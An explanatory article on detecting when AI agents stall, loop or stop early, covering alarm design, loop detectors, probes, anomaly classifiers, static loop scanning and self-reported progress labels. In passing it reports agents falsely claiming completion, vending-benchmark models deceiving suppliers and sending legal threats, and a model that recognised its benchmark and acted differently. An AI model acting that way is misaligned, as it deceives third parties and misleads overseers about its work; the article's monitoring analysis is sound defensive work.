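An output check runs when an agent declares a task finished. Separate software looks for the file or record that the task should have changed, such as the ride booking that the agent in *iOSWorld* never made. The check catches agents that stop early or falsely claim completion, but it can't detect an agent that never declares the task finished. If the agent justifiably refuses a task, the check has to look for the logged decision instead.

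*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) ranks checks on completed work by rigour. Exact tests come first, followed by fixed rules such as a required file format, delayed evidence such as a customer's response, a verdict from another model, and human approval. Of 50 publicly shared agent loops, half relied mainly on exact tests, a fifth on fixed rules and 22% on a model's verdict. The ranking favours checks that a machine can settle at once, but these don't necessarily show whether the work was useful. A customer's response may take a day, but it shows much more about whether a reply helped than an instant format check does.

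A system can lose work between stages even when each stage passes its own check. In an example from Google's guide, one stage adds a field to the data, and the next stage drops it because it isn't built to handle that field. Both stages report success, but the user never gets the data. Measuring the final output reveals this loss.

### Test tasks with known answers

The shop can also set up a test customer with a test order, submit "Where is my parcel?" through the real web form, and check that the reply contains the right tracking number. Google's guide recommends passing test data through the live system and comparing the actual outputs with the expected ones, which it calls "golden data".

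A test ticket exercises the form, queue, agent and mail server together, and checks both that an answer arrives and that it is correct. But it can miss a stall that affects only other kinds of ticket. If the refund tool hangs, parcel questions may still get correct answers. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to setting alarms on service targets, warns that artificial traffic can usually imitate only a small part of what users request. Refund tests also need safeguards against moving real money.

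### When each alarm goes off

Suppose one ticket arrives each minute, and the agent stops at 10:00 after answering the last waiting ticket. On a quiet night, tickets arrive only at quarter past and quarter to each hour, and the agent stops at 02:00, again with no tickets waiting. The hourly summary is up to date in both cases. The table gives the delay between the stop and each alarm.

| Signal | Alarm rule | Busy day | Quiet night | Reading when there is no work |
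|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion count | None for 15 minutes | 15 min | False alarms all night | Zero, as in a total stall |
| Oldest waiting ticket | Older than 20 minutes | 21 min | 35 min | No value |
| Backlog growth | Up by 20 tickets | 20 min | 9 h 45 min | Zero |
| Freshness | Hourly summary over 75 minutes old | 75 min | 75 min | Stale, unless the job records an empty hour |
| Reconciliation | On the hour, any ticket unanswered after 30 minutes | 60 min | 60 min | Nothing due, nothing done |
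| Output check | A declared reply is missing | Never | Never | No checks run |
| Test ticket | Sent every ten minutes from five past; no correct reply within ten minutes | 15 min | 15 min | A normal result |

The completion count is least reliable at night. Even a healthy agent finishes only one ticket every half hour then, so the 15-minute rule keeps raising alarms. Arrivals are also irregular. If tickets arrive at random and average two an hour, the chance that none arrives in a given hour is e⁻², or 14%, and the chance that none arrives in three hours is e⁻⁶, or 0.25%. During the day, the chance that no ticket arrives in a given 15 minutes is e⁻¹⁵, about three in ten million. To make false alarms that unlikely at night, the shop would have to wait seven and a half hours before raising an alarm.

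A better rule raises an alarm only if a ticket has been waiting for the whole 15 minutes. The night alarm would then come 30 minutes after the stop. If the rule checked only whether a ticket was waiting at that moment, the alarm would go off as soon as a customer wrote after a long lull.

A blank reading can mean that the queue is empty or that the monitor has lost its connection to it, so the software should record "queue empty" explicitly. Macedo similarly recommends that agent loops end in named states that distinguish "no-op", meaning there was nothing to do, from "stalled".

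Test tickets give the steadiest result because they don't depend on customers. The age of the oldest ticket is a useful second measure because it covers every kind of ticket and reacts within 35 minutes, even at night.

Low traffic also distorts error rates. In Google's example, a service gets ten requests an hour and aims for 99.9% success. One failed request uses up 13.9% of the failures allowed in 30 days. For a system that handles two tickets an hour with the same target, one failure would use up 69%. Google suggests adding artificial traffic, combining related services or measuring over a longer period.

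Adding test tickets or pooling requests with another service can hide a stall. Suppose the shop gets two real tickets in an hour and adds one test ticket a minute. If both real tickets fail and all the tests pass, the combined failure rate is 2 out of 62, or 3.2%. The rate is the same if the other 60 requests come from a healthy chat service. The shop should count real tickets separately, even if there are only a few.

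### A quantity that cannot fall forever

For some programs, an engineer can prove in advance that the work will end. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attaches a value to each point in a program and shows that every step lowers it. The values come from a well-ordered set, such as the positive whole numbers, so they can't decrease forever and the program must stop.

If no more tickets can join the 140 that piled up overnight, and each takes at most 12 steps, the value can be a pair made up of the tickets left and the steps left on the current ticket. Floyd compares such pairs by their first numbers, and by their second only if the first are equal. One step takes the agent from (140, 5) to (140, 4). Finishing the ticket takes it from (140, 1) to (139, 12), which still counts as a decrease. Because every step decreases the pair, the batch must end.

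If remaining work can be reported as any fraction, an agent can estimate that it has 10% left, then 5%, then 2.5%, and continue that sequence forever without finishing, so the choice of which values the measure can take matters.

Floyd's method shows that work eventually ends by requiring each step to lower a value that can't decrease forever. This requirement is a safety property, so a monitor can report the first step that violates it. Meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee that the work is useful, though. In a harness with a 50-step limit, the number of steps left falls with each step even if the agent spends all 50 on the same search.

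A live queue has no such value because each new ticket raises the total. Floyd also pointed out that some programs, such as certain automatic theorem provers, can't be guaranteed to end without losing much of their power.

Open-ended work is also hard to measure because the number of failing tests can rise while an agent is making progress. Suppose 12 of a program's tests fail. An agent correctly changes how the program stores dates, and 35 more tests fail because the code that reads the dates has not been updated yet. As the agent updates that code, the count falls from 47 to 30, then to 9. An alarm on any increase would interrupt this sound repair halfway through.

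The shop could instead track the lowest count so far and stop the agent after 50 steps without a new low. Floyd's pairs apply again, with the lowest count first and the steps left before the limit second. Each step either lowers the first number or leaves it unchanged and lowers the second, so a run that starts with 12 failing tests can last at most 12 × 50 = 600 steps. However, the rule also stops a good repair that needs 51 steps to reach a new low.

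### Tests, features and milestones

Teams that use agents on open-ended work mostly rely on approximate measures of completed work. Carlini, whose agents built a compiler, used the number of tests passed. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block commits that broke existing code. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, the count could rise little further, and the agents moved on to compiling real programs. The count also didn't measure the speed of the compiled code, and the finished compiler produced slower code with every optimization switched on than GCC did with none.

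A checklist of features is harder to exhaust, but a large feature may take a day of good work before anyone can tick it off. Milestones within each task show progress earlier, but they may count work that nobody can use yet.

Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) reports two measures for its benchmark of 30 programming tasks: the pass rate and the completion rate, which measures how close each run came to a full solution. The two can differ widely. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a completion rate of 80.9% but passed only 40.0% of the tasks. In September, GPT-6 Astra had a completion rate of 82.2% and a pass rate of 28.0%. If a passed run counts as 100% complete, the failed runs averaged about 68% completion for Sonnet and 75% for Astra.

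The model with slightly more partial progress finished fewer tasks, although with only 30 tasks the difference in pass rates could be due to chance. A high completion rate suggests that the agent isn't stuck at the start, but it shouldn't count towards finished work.

### When a simulated business stops selling

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs directly measured when agents stopped producing results. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 in cash and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent ordered stock by email, had the stock loaded into the machine and set prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and the researchers recorded how long sales took to stop for good.

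| Operator | Mean units sold | Mean days until sales stopped | Share of the run | Mean final worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,560 | 102 | 82% | $2,218 |
| o3-mini | 831 | 86 | 80% | $907 |
| Human (one run) | 344 | 67 | 100% | $844 |
| GPT-4o mini | 473 | 71 | 73% | $582 |
| GPT-4o | 258 | 65 | 50% | $335 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23 | 8 | 13% | $373 |

The share of the run completed before sales stopped is a better measure for finding stalls than the number of days, because runs differ in length. The human was still selling when the session ended on day 67, while GPT-4o mini stopped selling on day 71 of a longer run.

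Final net worth is a poor indicator of whether a run stalled. One Sonnet run sold nothing but finished with $476 because it had paid only 12 days of fees. Four models averaged less than that, even though all four made some sales.

Many stalls began when an agent assumed that an order had arrived before it had. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent then spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls instead of making them. A count of tool calls would have revealed this stall, but not Haiku's. In one run, Haiku emailed a supplier every day with growing legal threats over goods that had been delivered. Its pattern of tool use resembled Sonnet's, but it made almost no sales.

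Backlund and Petersson used the date of each stall to test whether agents failed because their memory had filled up. If so, sales should have stopped at roughly the time memory became full. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory was full, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167.

The measure works only after a run is over because, as with any liveness property, the expected event could still happen while the run continues. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared its business a failure at message 245, discovered much later that its products had arrived, and started selling. Anyone trying to detect a stall during the run would have needed to set a limit on days without a sale.

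Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year, and GPT-6 Astra leads its September 2026 ranking with an average of $15,515. The company observes that the top models tend to use tools at a steady rate all year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. All three deceived suppliers, so a rising balance isn't always progress an owner would want.

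The new benchmark scores only the year-end bank balance. An agent could earn $10,000 by August, stop selling and still rank well. A graph of the balance over time would show the stall. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, notes that final outcomes alone explain little about why agents succeed or fail. An agent that sells steadily can also earn far less than is possible. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's result.

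Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in a benchmark where AI models run a vending machine for a year, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model recognised the benchmark, recalled details from its paper and suspected that customer complaints were test questions. It placed small orders and missed wholesale prices. An agent that recognises the shop's test tickets might also treat them differently from real ones, so the test tickets should look like ordinary mail.

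Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI systems start real businesses. In early December 2026 it listed 15 businesses, all of which had lost money and ten of which had made no sales. New businesses usually spend before they sell, so the lack of sales doesn't prove that those ten had stalled, but their spending isn't evidence of progress either.

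## Detecting loops and stalls inside an agent's run

Measures of completed work reveal a stall only once the work is late. The harness can often detect one sooner, because it handles every call the agent makes and every result the agent gets. The detectors that use the least compute only count steps. Others compare each step with earlier ones, and those that use the most compute have a trained model judge whether the agent is making progress.

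### Limits on turns, time and spending

To enforce a hard limit, the harness tracks one number, such as calls made, minutes elapsed or dollars spent, and stops the run when that number reaches a maximum. Suppose the shop's agent normally needs 12 calls per ticket, each call costs two cents, and the shop sets a limit of 60 calls. No ticket can then cost more than $1.20, as long as the harness counts every call.

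A limit of 60 calls per run caps the waste from a stalled agent but doesn't detect the stall. If an agent starts repeating itself at call 10, it makes 50 useless calls before the harness stops it. The harness also stops an agent that is making good progress on a hard ticket but needs 65 calls to finish. The call count is 60 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Lowering the limit would reduce the wasted calls but interrupt more agents that are doing good work.

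Default limits differ widely. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a default limit of 500 iterations per run and an optional spending limit, according to its *Get Conversation* documentation. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, stops after 25 steps by default, according to *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026). Frameworks count steps differently, but an agent that searched an order history 500 times could complete most or all of those searches before reaching OpenHands' default limit.

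Detecting a hung call requires a time limit, because neither the number of calls nor the bill rises while the agent waits. Many harnesses check their limits only between steps, so a hung call prevents the next check from running. The pause command in OpenHands similarly takes effect only after the current model call has finished. A time limit therefore needs a separate timer that can abandon a call in progress.

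The harness should also record "stopped at the limit" as its own outcome. If the share of tickets that end this way doubles in a week, either the agent has started looping or the tickets have become harder, and both are worth investigating.

### Exact repetition

The next cheapest method checks whether the agent has already taken the same step and got the same result. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give a precise version. Let *a*ₜ be the tool call at step *t* and *o*ₜ the result. A function *κ* rewrites each call in a standard form, so that differences in formatting don't matter. The signature of a step is *x*ₜ = (*κ*(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ), and the step is a repeat if

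*x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some earlier step *i* < *t*.

In practice, the harness can store each signature as a hash, a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same input.

| Step | Call | Result | Hash | Seen before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search orders for "blue kettle" | No orders | 3fa1 | No |
| 2 | Open customer 4471 | Customer record | 90c2 | No |
| 3 | Search orders for "kettle in blue" | No orders | b71e | No |
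| 4 | Search orders for "blue kettle" | No orders | 3fa1 | Yes, at step 1 |
| 5 | Track parcel 881 | In transit | 52d8 | No |
| 6 | Track parcel 881 | Delivered | e604 | No |
| 7 | Search orders for "blue kettle" | No orders | 3fa1 | Yes, at steps 1 and 4 |

Step 6 makes the same call as step 5 but isn't a repeat, because the result is new. Step 3 repeats step 1's search in different words, but the method doesn't detect the repeat.

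Many harnesses compare each step only with a window of recent ones. A harness with a two-step window would miss both repeats in the table, because it would compare step 4 only with steps 2 and 3, and step 7 only with steps 5 and 6. Hashes take little memory, so a harness can easily keep hundreds of them.

Choosing what to leave out of each result before hashing is harder. If each result includes the time of day, every hash is new and the detector never fires. But if the harness removes all numbers, "47 tests failed" and "30 tests failed" become identical, and a successful repair looks like a loop.

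A single repeat is a weak sign of failure. Across six models, Chen and colleagues found that 59.5% of runs with a repeat failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. If a harness had stopped that model at its first repeat, 52% of the stopped runs would otherwise have succeeded. Part of the gap probably arises because hard tasks cause both repetition and failure.

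They also found that one reason agents repeat themselves is that harnesses replace older steps with a summary when a run outgrows the amount of text the model can handle. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that need many tool calls, the small model Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 29.0% of runs with the full history and 57.3% with summaries. In a separate test on 300 saved histories, they deleted the record of the latest completed call, and the model made the same call again 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. The detector should therefore keep its hashes outside the agent's history, where a summary can't erase them.

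Chen and colleagues then trained the agent on its own loops, teaching it to prefer the call that had eventually broken each loop over the repeated one. The share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B repeated itself fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and its average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than five, but its success rate only rose from 25.1% to 25.9%. That model seems to have looped mostly because it couldn't do the task, and removing the loops mainly saved money. The success rate of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

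Another method counts a streak of repeated calls for each tool. *Doom Loop Detection* describes such a detector from OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models. Each repeated call adds one to the tool's streak. Calls to other tools in between don't reset the streak, but changing the inputs does. Five identical calls sent at once count as one, because the model had not yet seen any result when it sent them. By default, the detector compares only inputs, so unlike the hash method, it would count step 6 in the table as a repeat.

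Detecting a loop doesn't always end it. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for analysing DNA sequencing data, has a detector that responds to repeated calls by prompting the model to stop and summarise. The detector fired 14 times and ended the loop in 12 cases. In the other two, the agent continued until it hit the limit on calls, so any loop detector still needs a hard limit as a backup.

### The five rules in OpenHands

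OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* documents a widely cited set of rules, which are on by default. The detector checks everything since the user's last message for five patterns.

| Pattern | Alarm when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same action, same result | It happens four times | Listing the same folder again and again |
| Same action, error | It happens three times | Running a command that doesn't exist |
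| Monologue | The agent sends three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress | Announcing a plan and never starting it |
| Alternation | Two action-result pairs alternate for six cycles | Opening file A, then file B, then file A |
| Full memory | Errors about the length of the history keep recurring | Shortening the history without making it short enough |

Errors have a lower threshold than ordinary results, presumably because a command that has failed three times in the same way is less likely to be part of a sensible plan. Developers can change the thresholds for the first four patterns. When the detector halts a run, the run can end with the status "stuck". OpenHands keeps this status separate from "finished" and "error", so operators can count stalls directly.

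The rules take little compute and are easy to predict, but they miss some loops. OpenHands compares actions by tool, content and the agent's stated reasoning, so an agent that runs the same command four times with a different explanation each time should not trigger the first rule. A cycle of three actions (A, B, C, A, B, C) also goes undetected, because it is neither a single action repeated in a row nor an alternation between two.

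A general rule would cover cycles of any length. The harness can report a loop of length *p* if *x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋ₚ has held for each of the last *m* × *p* steps, where *m* is the number of repetitions it requires. With *p* = 1 and *m* = 3, the rule requires four identical steps in a row, and with *p* = 3 it detects the cycle of three. Checking every *p* up to ten takes a few dozen comparisons per step.

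Other tools set different thresholds. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* fires on the third identical call. An example configuration in openskynet's *loop-detection.md* warns after eight repeats and blocks after 16. The wide range suggests these numbers are rules of thumb. A team can choose a better threshold by running the detector over its own recorded runs and counting how many successful runs each threshold would have stopped.

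None of the five rules would have caught the agent that searched the order history 500 times, because it changed the wording of each search.

### Repetition in different words

To catch reworded repeats, the harness can compare meanings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, or vector, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

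cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The harness embeds each new step, compares it with recent ones and counts a near-repeat when the similarity exceeds a threshold. This adds one call to a small model at every step.

The main problem is that similar text can describe different work. "Refund order 8810" and "Refund order 8811" are nearly identical, but they are refunds for two different customers. An agent that processes 200 invoices the same way will look like it is stuck in a loop. The shop can avoid most of these false alarms by flagging a loop only when the results are similar too. Refunds for two orders return different confirmation numbers. The harness should compare such fields exactly, because an embedding may well blur the difference. Five hundred searches that all return "no orders" produce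 nothing new, so they would still be flagged.

Jaccard similarity takes less compute because it doesn't use a model. It divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. "Blue kettle order" and "kettle order March" share two words out of four, which gives 0.5. But "lost parcel" and "missing package" score zero, even though they mean the same thing to a customer.

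*AgentLoop* (2026) uses a better criterion, whether another round is likely to add any information. Its controller checks whether the answer is complete, what evidence is missing, and whether neighbouring rounds contribute little. Unlike similarity scores, it also distinguishes an agent that still lacks a fact and should continue searching from one that has all the facts but hasn't yet combined them into an answer, and so would gain nothing from more searching.

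### A second model, or a probe inside the first

Some stalls produce no repeated text. An agent may drift to another subject or keep making the same argument in different words. Khan and Khan try to detect these stalls in two ways with their Cognitive Companion, which they tested mostly on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google.

After every second step, the first version sends the same Gemma model a separate request to classify the agent as looping, drifting, stuck or on track, based on the three latest steps. If the model detects a problem, it writes a sentence of advice, which the software adds to the agent's instructions. These checks took about 11% of the total running time.

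The second version reads the agent's hidden states, the internal numbers that a model computes while it produces text. The software takes 2,560 of these numbers from layer 28 of the model's 42 layers, averages them over the last ten tokens to get a vector *φ*, and computes

P(degraded) = *σ*(*w*·*φ* + *b*),

where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The software intervenes if the result exceeds 0.55. Because the model computes the hidden states anyway, Khan and Khan measured no extra running time.

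The evidence for the probe is very thin. It was trained on 35 examples, ten of them degraded, and the labels came from the first version of the Companion rather than from people. On held-out examples, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.840, meaning it rates a randomly chosen degraded step above a randomly chosen healthy one about 84% of the time. This was the best of four layers; the others scored between 0.72 and 0.78. The probe separated its training examples perfectly at every layer, but a formula with 2,560 weights can almost always separate 35 points, whatever their labels. A second round of data collection produced only three degraded examples, too few to compute a score.

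The first version doesn't look reliable either. On one task, a discussion of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), it cut the average word overlap between successive steps from 0.367 to 0.176. Khan and Khan then ran six tasks three times each and reported effect sizes (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). Across the six tasks, the second model had almost no effect on repetition (0.014). The probe reduced repetition more (0.646), but its effect varied so much between tasks that this could easily be chance.

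The paper recommends using the Companion on open-ended tasks and leaving it off for structured ones, such as designing an algorithm. Its per-task results don't support this. The second model's effects on quality in the two structured tasks were −0.82 and +0.77, which average about zero, but the summary by category gives −0.29. The probe's two effects average +0.37, but the summary gives zero. The agent's own model also graded the quality.

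Khan and Khan call their work a feasibility study, and it is best read as one. Even a good probe would need access to hidden states, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't provide. A second model works with any agent, and a harness can limit its cost by calling it only after a cheaper detector has fired.

### Anomaly detectors trained on traces

Another approach learns what a normal run looks like from statistics about runs, ignoring what the agent writes. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues at IBM, 2025) applies this approach to two multi-agent systems. One answers questions about the stock market, and the other researches and writes documents.

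They recorded a trace of each run, a log of every call to an agent, tool or model. From each trace they computed 16 features, including the number of steps, the number of distinct steps, the tokens used and the time taken. They then trained several standard classifiers to separate normal runs from anomalous ones.

| | Stock market | Research and writing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4,725 | 894 |
| Anomalous runs | 2,921 | 573 |
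| Accuracy of XGBoost, trained on both kinds of run | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy of SVDD, trained on normal runs only | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy of k-means, trained without labels | 85.3% | 83.0% |

(The paper gives the first total as 4,275. But 525 prompts, three kinds of instructions and three models make 4,725 runs, which is also the sum of its normal and anomalous runs.)

These accuracies are less impressive than they look because of how Pathak and colleagues labelled the data. They counted a run as containing a cycle if it called any agent or tool more than once. One sensible retry after a network error therefore counts as an anomaly, and so does looking up two share prices with the same tool. A program could find every such cycle without any training by checking whether a run has more calls than distinct agents and tools. The classifiers relied most on counts of steps and tools, so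 they probably learned something close to the labelling rule.

The other two labels were errors and drift, where drift meant that an agent departed from the path an expert had laid down for the prompt. The paper also lists missing details in the final answer as a kind of silent failure, but no label covers it, so the accuracies don't measure whether the classifiers can find incomplete answers. In the stock market test, XGBoost missed 13 of 438 anomalies. The missed runs tended to be short and to have drifted without any cycle or error, and these are the cases where an operator would most need a trained detector.

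False alarms would also be a problem in ordinary use. In the research and writing test, the published figures imply that XGBoost flagged about six of 49 normal runs, or 12%. This had little effect on its accuracy because nearly two-thirds of the runs were anomalous. If only 20 of every 1,000 runs were anomalous, the detector would catch nearly all 20 but also raise about 120 false alarms, so only one alarm in seven would be real.

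Training on normal runs alone is more practical, since a team can collect them without waiting for failures. As built, though, these classifiers use totals for a whole run, such as its full duration, so they can identify a bad run only after it ends.

### Finding endless loops before deployment

Some loops can be found in an agent's code before it runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop*, the study that scanned 6,549 agent projects, introduces a tool called IAL-Scan to find them. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", a path through the code that can keep calling models, tools or other agents with no effective limit.

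Searching for loops in the source code isn't enough, because frameworks hide many of them. A developer may register a tool in one file and connect two agents in another, and the framework then creates the loop when the program runs. IAL-Scan works in four steps:

1. It translates code written for any of eight frameworks into a common list of facts: what controls each loop, which calls cost money, what data grows, and where limits and exits are.
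2. It connects these facts in a graph, with an arrow wherever one part of the program can lead to another.
3. It finds groups of nodes in which each node can reach all the others, since any such group can repeat. It keeps those that the agent can actually enter and that contain costly calls or growing data.
4. For each group, it asks what decides whether to continue, and whether a fixed limit covers the whole path.

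The study's main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project. One of its functions sends a conversation to a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and keeps looping as long as the model's response contains a tool request. When the request is for a web search, the function adds it and a tool message to the conversation and calls the model again.

The loop ends only when the model stops calling tools. The code has no maximum number of searches and no time limit. It contains a break command, but that command only exits a smaller loop inside the main one. IAL-Scan records the model-controlled exit but doesn't count it as a limit.

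Each round also makes the next one more expensive. If the conversation starts with *h* tokens and each round adds *r*, then *n* rounds send the model

*nh* + *rn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. With *h* = 2,000 and *r* = 500, a hundred rounds send about 2.7 million tokens, 13 times what they would send if the conversation didn't grow.

A limit on an inner loop doesn't stop the outer loop from running forever. Suppose one of the shop's agents drafts a reply in at most ten turns, and a second agent reviews the draft and can send it back. The limit applies to each draft separately, so if the reviewer never approves, the two agents can keep producing drafts forever. IAL-Scan would report the outer loop of drafting and review as uncovered.

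IAL-Scan first found 340 candidate loops. A language model then discarded those that looked harmless, which left 74. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. The other six had limits that the tool missed, such as a default setting in a framework. The most common faults were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14). One fault was in a sample assistant published by NVIDIA, which tells the model to "respond with a real output" whenever the response is empty, with no limit on the number of attempts.

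Of the 74 loops the tool reported, 68 were real, a precision of 91.9%. Precision does not measure how many loops the tool missed. The researchers looked for missed loops only in the 264 projects that contained candidates. They ran two other methods based on language models on those projects, checked 239 extra alerts and confirmed seven more loops. They did not search the remaining 6,285 projects this way, so the total number of loops in the collection is unknown.

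The filtering step also loses some real loops. Three runs of the whole process produced the same 340 candidates, but the final lists contained 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. A team with time to check more alerts by hand might prefer to skip the filter, although only one in five candidates would then be real.

Fixing everything IAL-Scan reports would ensure that the loops it found eventually stop, but not that they accomplish anything.

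### When repetition is normal

Every detector that relies on repetition can mistake polling (repeatedly checking whether something has happened yet) for a loop. If the shop's agent checks once a minute for a warehouse confirmation that takes 40 minutes, it makes about 40 identical calls and gets the same answer to nearly all of them. Under the first OpenHands rule, the harness could stop the agent after four calls.

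One fix is to exempt such calls. OpenRouter lets developers define for each tool which inputs count as the same, or tell the detector to skip particular calls. But an exemption also hides a real stall, for instance when the warehouse system has crashed and the confirmation will never come. openskynet instead has a separate detector for known polling calls that return no change, so these calls can have their own threshold. A better fix, where the tool permits it, is to replace the 40 checks with one call that waits for the confirmation and gives up after an hour. This removes the repetition from the run and limits the waiting time, which is what the shop cares about.

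Retries cause the same problem over shorter periods. If a service is down for two minutes, an agent that tries three times and then succeeds has done nothing wrong. Spacing the retries further apart helps, since three tries then cover a longer outage.

A detector that looks for repeated calls can also miss a loop if the calls vary. In an example from the OpenRouter documentation, a model puts a new timestamp in every call, so no two calls match. A developer can fix this by telling the detector to ignore the timestamp. But if an agent keeps making new repairs to the wrong problem, the developer has no such fix and can detect the stall only by measuring progress on the task itself.

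### Two agents that pass work back and forth

Loops between agents are even harder to detect, because each agent can behave normally. tianpan.co's *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* (2026), a blog post, describes an unnamed market research system in which two agents passed one conversation back and forth for eleven days. One dashboard counted transfers and the other counted tasks received. Both counts rose together, and nothing returned an error. The system cost $47,000 over four weeks, compared with its usual $127 a week. This is only an anecdote, but it shows the value of a simple spending cap. A weekly cap of ten times the usual bill would have stopped the system at $1,270.

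Limits on each agent don't help if every transfer starts a new run. A post on DEV Community points out that each agent then resets its counter when it hands the task over, so neither gets near its maximum. Each ticket has to record how many times it has been transferred, so that the harness can stop it at the sixth transfer, whichever agent holds it.

The harness can detect the loop, rather than only limit it, by monitoring the state that the agents share. For each ticket, it records a few facts that matter to the outcome, such as whether anyone has found the order, confirmed the damage or decided on a refund. At each transfer, it hashes these facts together with the name of the receiving agent, leaving out the time and the agents' messages to each other.

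| Transfer | To | Message | Order found | Damage confirmed | Decision | Seen before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refunds | "Customer reports a broken kettle" | Yes | No | None | No |
| 2 | Shipping | "We need the carrier's report first" | Yes | No | None | No |
| 3 | Refunds | "Damage claims are for your team" | Yes | No | None | Yes, at transfer 1 |
| 4 | Shipping | "We can't decide without a report" | Yes | No | None | Yes, at transfer 2 |

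The messages are all different and reasonable, so a detector that compares text would find little. At transfer 3, the shared state shows that the refund agent has the same ticket in the same condition as before. A fixed program would then repeat itself forever, but a language model might do something else on its second try, so the shop could wait for transfer 4 or 5 before raising an alarm.

If the two agents wait for each other instead of passing the ticket, no transfers happen and there is nothing to hash. tianpan.co's *The Agent That Deadlocked Waiting on Another Agent* (2026) observes that one agent often withholds a decision until the other confirms something, while the other won't confirm until it has the decision. Database locks are seldom involved. The harness can still detect this circular wait the way it would detect a circle of locks, if it records which agent is waiting for whose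 answer.

Checking for repeated states doesn't catch every loop. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis about robots that move goods, distinguishes oscillation, in which robots return to an earlier arrangement, from livelock, in which they can keep dodging one another in new ways without ever repeating an arrangement or arriving. Similarly, a language-model planner can keep rewriting its plan each time a critic rejects it. If the hash includes the plan, each rewrite counts as a new state, so the check misses the loop.

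The remedy, as with the failing tests, is to count the steps since the last improvement instead of waiting for a state to repeat. *What happens when an AI agent gets stuck in an infinite loop*, an investor's account of a system he built, describes software that ends a run after more than 15 tool calls without progress in the task's state. For the broken kettle, the harness could count the facts still missing and raise an alarm if that number hasn't reached a new low in 15 calls. This catches both the agents that pass the same ticket back and forth and the planner that keeps rewriting, without comparing text.

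The reliability of such a counter depends on who updates the facts. If the refund agent can mark the damage as confirmed merely by stating it, a false entry looks like progress and resets the count. The harness should change that field only when the carrier's report arrives.

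## Whether an agent can report its own progress

Many harnesses also rely on the agent to signal when to stop. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, looked at how 17 popular agent frameworks decide after each turn whether to continue. In 13 of them, the decision depends on something the model produces. Two check its text for an agreed phrase, three give it a tool for declaring the task finished, and six stop when a reply contains no tool call. The other two don't document the signal. The researchers picked the frameworks by hand, so 13 out of 17 isn't an estimate for agents in general.

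Under the no-tool-call rule, a run can end without the model claiming to have finished. If the shop's agent writes "I'll check with the warehouse next" and calls no tool, the run is over. The coding agent OpenHands has a separate "stuck" status but records such a run as "finished", so its count of stuck runs misses agents that stop in the middle of a task.

The model's reports are thus part of the monitor, whether or not anyone designed them that way.

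### Four stage labels

Wang and colleagues tested these reports on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. They mainly used its telecom tasks, in which an agent helps a simulated customer fix a phone problem and both can change settings. They added an instruction to end every message to the customer with one of four labels.

- NEEDS_INFO: the agent is still gathering information.
- READY: the agent is about to act but has changed nothing yet.
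- POST_OBS: something has changed, but the task isn't finished.
- COMPLETED: nothing remains to be done.

Their software determines the true stage before checking the agent's label. It replays the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and reads the resulting state. The state is the same in the first two stages, so either label counts as correct until it changes.

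Four of the 11 models that ran all 114 telecom tasks almost always left the label out, while the other seven included it in at least 93% of messages. The table shows how often six models gave the right label. Claude Opus 5 ran only some of the tasks.

| Model | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
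| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |

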